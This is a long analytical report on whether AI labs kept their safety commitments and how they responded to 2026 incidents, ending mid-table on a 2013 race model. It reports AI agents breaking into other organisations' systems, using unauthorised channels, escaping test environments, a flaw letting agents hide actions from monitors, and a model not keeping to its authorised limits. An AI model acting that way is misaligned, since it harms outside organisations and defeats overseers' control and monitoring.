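Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted eight voluntary commitments from the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined in September and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues checked all 16 companies against these commitments, which they divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

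The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 76.7 per cent. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent.

| Commitment | Example of an indicator | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | Watermarks that show where content came from | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | Their limits and the results of safety tests | 64% |
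| Research risks to society | Power for trust and safety teams | 55% |
| Share information about risks | Exchanges with governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find flaws | Outside testers | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | Research on climate or cancer | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Prizes that cover AI systems | 34% |
| Protect model weights | A programme to detect insider threats | 17% or 23% |

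The study gives two inconsistent averages for the last commitment. Its summary gives 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, while its detailed results give 22.9 per cent, with ten at zero. They differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, has zero in the summary but full marks in the detailed results.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, so they could fulfill the others privately. Some of the 16 hardly develop models and so have few weights to protect.

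High scores can also be misleading. Companies that make no audio or images passed most of the watermarking indicators automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any step in the right direction, even when the same company also took steps in the wrong one.

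The study therefore cannot show how many of the promises the companies broke. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74 per cent for disclosure, while the other ten averaged 41 per cent. The pessimists worried most about companies like these six. However, OpenAI earned no point for giving its trust and safety teams power, which is consistent with what happened to its Superalignment team.

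### Missing, broken or rewritten

The broad claim that labs would abandon promises of caution under pressure can mean three things, and the record is different for each.

If the pessimists' prediction meant that labs would make no serious promises at all, it was wrong about the leading labs. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic and 11 other companies had published safety frameworks by early 2026, and the first framework included a promise to pause. Little in the 2017 texts suggested this would happen. But the promises were least developed for the most dangerous models. Anthropic reached ASL-3 in May 2025 without having clearly defined the safeguards for ASL-4, and by February 2026 it had dropped ASL-4 from its plans.

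Events partly support the claim that labs would break their promises. The clearest case is OpenAI's broken promise of computing power to its alignment team, and xAI missed its own deadline. The known breaches of the scaling policies themselves are mostly small. After its policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others and not properly established the safety margin in one area. The labs report on their own compliance, so there may be other breaches.

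The sceptics' most accurate prediction was that labs would rewrite their commitments, though it too was only partly borne out. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause without ever having had to keep it, and it narrowed its security standard just before that standard took effect. But Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards even though they were expensive, and OpenAI's 2026 revision appears to have added costs.

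How much this favours the pessimists depends on which view theirs is compared with. Suppose, as a guess, that a sceptic in 2023 gave a 75 per cent chance that Anthropic would drop the promise within three years, and a supporter gave 25. The likelihood ratio is then 3 in the sceptic's favour. Suppose also that the sceptic gave a 50 per cent chance that labs would apply costly safeguards without proof of danger, and the supporter gave 90. Labs did apply them, so the ratio for that prediction is about 0.6, which offsets part of the sceptic's gain. The rewriting is almost no evidence for the pessimists over the commercial baseline, because companies in many industries have adopted voluntary codes while regulation was threatening and loosened them when competition grew.

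### What the law now requires

Hubinger's plan depended on governments turning the policies into law, and this has partly happened. Williams and Freund name three laws that build on the labs' frameworks: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. In Europe, developers of the most capable models have been legally required to assess and reduce the models' risks since August 2025. Most of the leading labs have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply.

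OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025, but these laws have already led it to address the risk again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations, covers "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The European code lists the same four risks.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Before the law took effect in 2026, such a dispute would have concerned only the company's reputation.

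California's new law sets no limit on acceptable risk, however. A developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, so the law would have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause as it did. The European code goes further, since its signatories agree to continue with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, though they write the criteria for that judgement themselves.

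## Warnings and pauses, from the 2023 open letter to the 2026 halts in training

About six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it paused some of its training anyway. OpenAI stopped more of its work than Anthropic did, in the summer of 2026 and again in September. Both labs had found that models being tested had broken into other organisations' computers. These halts are the best evidence so far on whether a warning can make a lab stop.

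### What Yudkowsky and Soares claimed about warnings

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky predicted "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI", meaning that no earlier sign would convince everybody at once. He expected many warning signs, but thought that people would always be able to argue about them. He did not predict that nobody would react to them, although the title can sound that way.

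Yudkowsky argued partly from history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky reasoned that if the people closest to the work could be so wrong, outsiders had little chance of seeing AGI coming. He also described a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future was not based on any model of progress.

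The events of 2026 were warning shots rather than fire alarms in this sense. A warning shot shows that something is dangerous but may be little evidence of how close AGI is. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of an AI trying to break out of a lab. Its example of a fire alarm is an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided that people had widely agreed beforehand that this meant AGI was near.

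Yudkowsky's essay also describes a "law of continued failure" that applies to warning shots. His example is a country that protects every bank account with an unencrypted nine-digit password. If a hundred million passwords leaked, he would not expect the country to fix the problem properly, because a country able to do so would never have set up such a system. He saw no "threshold crossed, that suddenly causes people to wake up" and do things correctly.

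Soares applied similar reasoning to AI accidents in 2022. He said the idea that a warning shot would wake people up sounded like "wishful thinking from the world where the world has a competent response" to COVID-19. By his account, the American government had instead banned private tests, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought and warned citizens not to use such equipment. He expected a shaken world to end up in "some even stranger state, not in your favorite state". He said his argument would no longer hold if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

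Yudkowsky's main claim was about shared recognition that AGI is near, and Soares was writing about society as a whole. Neither wrote that no lab would ever pause, so a lab could stop training for a year without refuting either of them. The blunter claim that warnings would not make labs stop is an inference from the law of continued failure and should be judged separately.

### Promises and petitions before 2026

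In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. The charter gave a typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI is not known to have used this clause. The company reserved the right to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and a company raising billions to beat its rivals has good reasons to say no. The closest it came to using the clause may have been the board's brief merger talks with Anthropic in November 2023.

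On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Musk, who had registered xAI about two weeks earlier. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. No leading lab announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Google announced in May that its next model, Gemini, was already in training.

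The public went about a year without a model better than GPT-4, roughly twice as long as the pause proposed in the letter, but only because rivals needed that long to catch up.

Yudkowsky did not sign the open letter. He wrote in *Time* magazine that it understated the danger and asked for too little, and he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Two months later Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit them to any particular action, and their labs kept training models.

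By the end of 2023, the heads of three leading labs had publicly accepted that their technology might kill everyone, and none had slowed down because of it. The record up to then makes the blunt claim look correct, but the letter and the statement were arguments, and neither followed an accident.

### The incidents and halts of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during OpenAI's tests of their cyber skills. OpenAI said the agents were running with reduced safeguards and took actions that conflicted with the goals of their tasks. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and entered other people's systems.

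OpenAI first halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that its largest planned reinforcement learning run "remains on hold". OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

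OpenAI said these measures were very expensive and delayed its research, but later acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research".

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

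OpenAI's second halt was broader. On 20 September one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use of them that involved tools. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

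During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October.

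That three-week gap shows how little outsiders could follow, and they could not check the repairs either. METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told both groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

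### The labs ask for a slowdown

In late July, while OpenAI was still investigating the attack, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,386 signatories. They wrote that labs might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Sutskever and Schulman signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, records that Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders also signed, and that the company endorsed the statement.

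The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, one of the signatories, said that most of those he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Yudkowsky would be unlikely to call that stopping. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the labs at the time shared the belief that a slowdown might be necessary and that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

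The warnings grew stronger in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the two leading labs of gambling with people's lives, in a post viewed more than 172 million times. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that Evan Hubinger, who had defended Anthropic's scaling policy in 2023, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

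On 12 September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (Homeland Security News Wire) lists the three steps he proposed as independent safety reviewers inside the labs, common standards among democratic countries and, eventually, global agreements. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period.

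President Trump refused. He called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" and said that whoever wins with AI wins. House Speaker Mike Johnson said industries could regulate themselves. Vice President JD Vance said the companies already had the power to prevent bad outcomes: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China dismissed the campaign as a "Cold War tactic".

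Vance had a point. Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time, but were competing with each other and preparing to sell shares. OpenAI did say it would not go public that year while its safety work continued, which is a real commercial sacrifice if safety was the main reason.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and none of these measures requires a company to slow down.

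### After the accord

By early December Congress had passed no law on the subject. On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Amodei published a second essay, this time calling for mandatory rules. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), he suggested that the government should be able to block training and releases, and that labs should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. The same day Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Hassabis backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs could afford the rules but start-ups could not.

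Amodei also announced another delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety work.

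A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which reproduced Amodei's announcement, asked how anybody could tell this from an ordinary gap between training runs. Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and have other uses for its chips. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. But Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in October in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement can bring legal penalties, so even this sceptical blogger believes the company postponed something.

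After the September essay, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they have let evaluators in but given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### How much the labs stopped

| Dates in 2026 | What stopped | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
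| July and August | OpenAI: research runs with code or internet tools | Resumed case by case; some still paused in mid-August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| By 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The same attack |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | At least ten days | The attack, and signs of Astra's cyber abilities |
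| Summer | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Several weeks | Break-ins by its own models |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reaching the internet |
| October | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | Poor results in internal tests |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, by its own account |

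In each of these cases, the lab itself decided what to stop and when to resume. The government's June order to suspend Fable 5 was different because it concerned a finished product and national security.

The halts were short by the pessimists' standard. The careful project Yudkowsky describes needs at least a year, and Soares hoped for three. The halts of eleven days and six weeks were about 3 and 12 per cent of a year. They look longer against the pace of the race, because leads on Epoch AI's index have typically lasted about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could use up most of a lab's lead. Amodei made a similar argument, though a late start in pretraining affects a lab's position only when the finished model arrives late.

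Customers noticed little change. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the second essay, according to Tech Trenches. Index funds had to buy them that day, so it is hard to say how investors judged the delay.

Rivals mostly endorsed slowing down but did not announce that they had. Google DeepMind and xAI are not known to have stopped any training in response to OpenAI's pauses. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, although Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Anthropic's summer halt coincided with OpenAI's but followed incidents at Anthropic itself, so it is weak evidence that one lab's pause leads to another's.

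In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes a more serious pause by one company. The lab would stop at least all its frontier training runs, using its own definition of "frontier", and move the staff to alignment and products. It would resume if the other labs did not follow. OpenAI came close to meeting the first condition for 11 days in September, but it halted training for repairs and made no offer to rivals. Anthropic moved staff as Irving suggests, but it postponed only one run and kept improving its existing models. Nobody has yet tried Irving's version, so it is unknown whether rivals would respond.

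In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project called Amodei's measures a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

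### Did the warnings work?

Yudkowsky's main claim, that no sign of approaching AGI would convince everyone, has held so far. When the heads of the leading labs agreed that the danger was urgent, the president called it a hoax. But Yudkowsky deserves little credit for this prediction, because people hardly ever all agree on a political question.

Inside the industry, something closer to an alarm went off, because people could see that others were worried too. More than a thousand employees signed the same statement, and within weeks their chief executives were publicly agreeing with each other. Yudkowsky had expected that heads of major research groups would still be writing articles against worrying about the end of the world when AGI was almost complete, but in 2026 several of them were writing articles that shared the worry. His guess that any general panic would be "set off by a Hollywood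 movie, and focused on relatively trivial dangers" was not borne out. The alarm of September 2026 followed real break-ins and a researcher's resignation, and it was about losing control of AI.

Events partly bear out Soares's claim about warning shots. It fits the government's response well, which consisted of a dismissal, a voluntary accord and no new law. It fits the labs' response less well, because the incidents changed what the labs did as well as what they said.

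The blunt claim that warnings would not make labs stop is also partly borne out. No lab heeded the 2023 letter, and the claim seems to hold for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2026. It was wrong about OpenAI and Anthropic, which both stopped work they wanted to do.

Someone could argue that the halts contradict the pessimists because the labs acted more cautiously each time. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped some work and let other research continue. In September, a much smaller lapse led it to halt nearly all work on its most capable models. By November, Anthropic was delaying a major training run without any incident. If the law of continued failure applied to these two labs, they should not have improved from one warning to the next.

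OpenAI acted only after its agents had attacked another company, and it mainly repaired its security. Each lab alone decided when it was safe to go on. This fits Yudkowsky's low opinion of the labs, but neither he nor Soares described such pauses beforehand. They can't claim the short pauses as a successful prediction, because their view would have fitted even better if the labs had done nothing.

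For a rough measure, suppose that a pessimist in 2022 gave a 35 per cent chance that at least two leading labs would halt some frontier training within three months of a serious incident, and that a believer in warning shots gave 75. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.5, against the pessimist. Suppose too that the pessimist gave a 95 per cent chance that no binding law or joint slowdown would follow within five months, and the believer 60. That ratio is about 1.6, which makes up for much of the first. (All four percentages are guesses.)

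The commercial baseline predicts the halts of the summer and September at least as well as either view. A company whose product has broken into another firm's computers faces lawsuits and angry customers, and it would normally stop to fix the product whatever it thought about AGI. The baseline explains the calls for legal limits less well, unless Sacks is right that the large labs expect such limits to hurt their smaller competitors more. It explains Anthropic's winter delay least well, because an ordinary company that had just sold shares to the public would have little reason to hold back its next product when nothing had gone wrong.

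## What other forecasters expected of the labs

Several people who took the danger of AGI seriously, but gave humanity better odds than Yudkowsky did, also wrote down what they expected of AI labs. Where both groups expected the same conduct from the labs, that conduct is no reason to prefer the pessimists' view. The statements in this section date from 2017 to 2025 and are rated using the same four verdicts.

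### Christiano's list of agreements

In June 2022, about three weeks after MIRI released *Six Dimensions*, Paul Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* in reply to another of Yudkowsky's texts, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe. Christiano listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, and most of what he wrote about institutions is among the agreements.

Christiano thought there would probably be no strong consensus about the danger until AI systems posed a serious existential risk every year. Even with a consensus, he saw a good chance that the world would respond in "a totally unproductive way". In 2019 he had thought it a toss-up whether humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, and COVID-19 made him less confident that it would. Soares drew the same lesson from the pandemic a month after Christiano wrote this. Christiano also agreed that many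 alignment projects avoid the key difficulties.

His first disagreement is mostly about science. He thought researchers could learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures before the attempt that has to succeed. But he noted that a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to solve the problem in time. In his view this made the institutional problem "vastly harder" and the scientific problem only somewhat harder. He was therefore more hopeful than Yudkowsky about the research, but not much more hopeful about the organisations that would have to use it.

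So far, the events of 2026 support what he wrote about consensus. They support Yudkowsky's view equally well, so the likelihood ratio between the two men is about 1 here. Both also hedged enough that neither deserves much credit.

Christiano also disagreed with Yudkowsky's view that the first lab with AGI should perform a "pivotal act", one decisive step that would end the danger from everyone else's AI. He thought this idea led to "unrealistic pictures of what AI labs should do", because aligned systems could also reduce the danger gradually, by helping with alignment research or by demonstrating the risk convincingly. If he is right, a lab has much less need for the long, secret lead that *Six Dimensions* calls for.

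He also complained that Yudkowsky had often expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. That forecast can't be settled until AGI exists, but it looks wrong. Anthropic alone employs thousands of people, and someone who knew only the usual history of expensive technologies would have expected a large industry.

Commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* still argue about whether Yudkowsky or Christiano has the better overall record. One puts Christiano ahead, though not by a huge margin. The forecasts they compare are mostly about the technology, with little about how labs behave.

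### Shah on whether developers would fix problems

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave an interview to AI Impacts in August 2019 (*Conversation with Rohin Shah*). He guessed, very roughly, a 90 per cent chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those worried about the long-term future did nothing more. Bergal called that figure unusually large in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (2019).

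His main reason was that AI would improve gradually. He expected systems to fail in small ways before they could fail lethally, and developers to fix the underlying fault rather than hide it and release the system again. If an AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at around 70 per cent.

Shah gave the example of fairness. Once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, researchers did a great deal of work on the problem. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. So he was predicting that labs would fix their products while still selling them, which they could do without ever pausing. In his own summary, quoted in *Why AI risk might be solved*, he said the likely crux was whether researchers would find real solutions or a "bandaid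 fix that doesn't scale".

The forecast about repairs has partly come true. OpenAI and Apollo's work on scheming fits it well, because they looked for deception in models that could not yet do much harm with it. OpenAI's repairs after the July 2026 attack fit less well, because they left open a way out that another model found in September, and most of the repairs OpenAI described were to the containment around its models. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to what Shah expected. Nobody knows yet whether any of these fixes will still work on much more capable systems.

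His interviewers also asked whether competition would push developers to build more powerful AI despite safety failures. Shah said this seemed "somewhat untrue" to him. He argued that a country threatening nuclear war wants to be able to hurt the other side, whereas an AI catastrophe would also kill the people who caused it. He also doubted that the race had a point at which somebody would win everything.

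Events have not supported that answer. Competition shortened OpenAI's safety tests, according to the testers, and Anthropic cited its competitors as the reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. Shah's narrower remark, that people would not race ahead "with no thought to safety", has been more accurate. It fits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but hardly fits xAI.

Shah named evidence that would change his mind, such as historical studies of how people dealt with new technologies, or analyses of how AI researchers deal with problems. The pessimists rarely did the same for their claims about labs. Shah was working at a lab by the time of 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, in which he stressed that knowing how to align a model is not enough, because a lab's managers must also pick the right methods and have the practical skill to apply them. Soares's requirement that a lab's bureaucracy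 recognise a real alignment solution is very similar.

### A board seat at OpenAI, and the careful lab

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, acted on its expectations in March 2017 by recommending a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. *OpenAI general support* (2017), published by Open Philanthropy, explains that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would buy. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, among other things.

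The same funder gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. This was one-eighth of what it had committed to an organisation that was building advanced AI, which MIRI warned nobody was fit to build.

Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements", though it said new ones would not surprise it. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy's good opinion of OpenAI may have been based partly on its view of people who would leave OpenAI within four years.

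Open Philanthropy's best forecast in the document was that if AI transformed the world within about twenty years, OpenAI would fairly likely be "an extraordinarily important organization". OpenAI's importance so far bears this out. Eight months after the document, Yudkowsky treated DeepMind as the obvious leader.

The expected influence on safety cannot be scored. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* says Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns", but that one director's effect on a board is hard to establish. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year and later voted to remove Altman. If Open Philanthropy hoped that directors who cared about safety could steer the company, the outcome of that vote is strong evidence that they could not.

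*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a blog post from spring 2017, argued that if the grant money meant little to OpenAI, its real gain was endorsement as a safety venture. That is another plausible drawback of the grant, though nobody has measured how much the endorsement helped OpenAI recruit or raise money.

In 2023 Karnofsky wrote that four things could improve humanity's odds: alignment research, better security, shared standards (even loose ones), and a successful, careful lab. Such a lab could pay for alignment research and develop practices for others to copy. He thought it could avoid speeding up the race much, and still make large profits, if it never released anything more advanced than its rivals had. He disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of Anthropic.

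Anthropic gave up that restraint the following year, when it released Claude 3 Opus and claimed that it beat GPT-4. The lab therefore did not behave as Karnofsky expected. His claim about profits is untested, because no leading lab has deliberately stayed behind for long. He had warned that a lab can nearly always argue that it must move fast and raise money now to do good later, and said he knew of no failsafe way to tell whether its leaders deserved trust.

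Karnofsky also expected society to handle AI risk badly. He thought good measures would go unused and even the best labs would employ reckless people. But he didn't think catastrophe had to follow, since most successful human efforts look chaotic up close. In late 2025 he gave roughly even odds of things going well even if humanity remained reckless, according to his interviewer, Wiblin. One chapter of the interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, is titled "The world is handling AGI about as badly as possible". A broken promise or a leak at a lab can't settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky, because both expected such things.

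Two of his claims in that interview are easier to test. He rejected the idea that everybody in AI wishes to slow down but feels forced to race. He was partly right. In 2026 the leading labs described their position in almost exactly those terms, but Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown. He also thought that labs could get large safety benefits at very little cost, so competitors would copy them. OpenAI's monitoring of its most capable training runs is not cheap, adding about 20 per cent to their computing cost, but other measures may be.

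### Two forecasts from 2023

In April 2023 Greg Colbourn asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good, why anybody expected AGI to turn out well. Two answers to the post, *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* (Colbourn, 2023), make claims about labs.

On 26 June 2023, Matthew Barnett described the future he thought most likely. Politicians would regulate AI before it was dangerous enough to take over, and governments would monitor computing power and software extensively. Labs would spend "many billions of dollars" on safety to pass government audits and win the public's trust. He put the chance of a sudden AI takeover that killed everyone in the single digits, in percentage terms.

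Governments have passed some AI laws, but none lets them monitor computing power on the scale Barnett described. His claim about timing can't be judged until there is an AI that could take over. His claim about spending can't be judged either, because labs don't publish what they spend on safety and could inflate the total by including ordinary product testing.

David Johnston, writing on the day Colbourn asked the question, expected less and was more accurate. He was more than 99 per cent confident that people would make "at least a commonsense level of investment" in keeping AI controllable. He meant as much as recent experience seemed to justify, which he thought was less than a careful view of the risks would warrant. This fits the summer of 2026 well, when the labs spent more on containing their models after the models had broken out. However, outside reviewers found no evidence of a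 meaningful safety team at xAI, so the forecast was only partly right. Johnston also set a low standard for the labs, much as the pessimists set a very high one when they predicted that no lab would be adequate.

Johnston gave a 65 per cent chance that this much investment would be enough, and a 70 per cent chance that politics would then turn out well. The chance of a good outcome by that route was therefore about 45 per cent.

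| Forecast | Made by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will be extremely important if powerful AI comes early | Open Philanthropy, 2017 | Borne out so far |
| A board seat will help to improve OpenAI's approach to safety | Open Philanthropy, 2017 | Not scorable |
| Developers will fix problems properly | Shah, 2019 | Partly borne out |
| Competition will not push developers on despite safety failures | Shah, 2019 | Not borne out |
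| There may be no consensus on the danger, and the world may respond badly | Christiano, 2022 | Borne out so far |
| A careful lab will avoid releasing anything ahead of its rivals | Karnofsky, 2023 | Not borne out |
| Broad regulation will come before AI can take over | Barnett, 2023 | Not scorable yet |
| Labs will spend many billions on safety | Barnett, 2023 | Not scorable |
| Labs will make at least a commonsense investment in control | Johnston, 2023 | Partly borne out |

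### A model of the race from 2013

Someone who wanted to predict the labs in 2017 from competition alone could have used a short mathematical model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. (A journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), followed.)

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

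A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, so a team doesn't mind who wins at *e* = 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster at *e* = 1. Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its safety level.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if it wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

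*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

More competitors mean less safety. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so its own carelessness seldom harms it, but skimping on safety improves its chances of winning as much as it would with fewer competitors.

The risk is greater when every team can see every other team's capability. The leader then sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival just behind it drops nearly all its precautions.

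The formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2, so that capability can vary twice as much as safety:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
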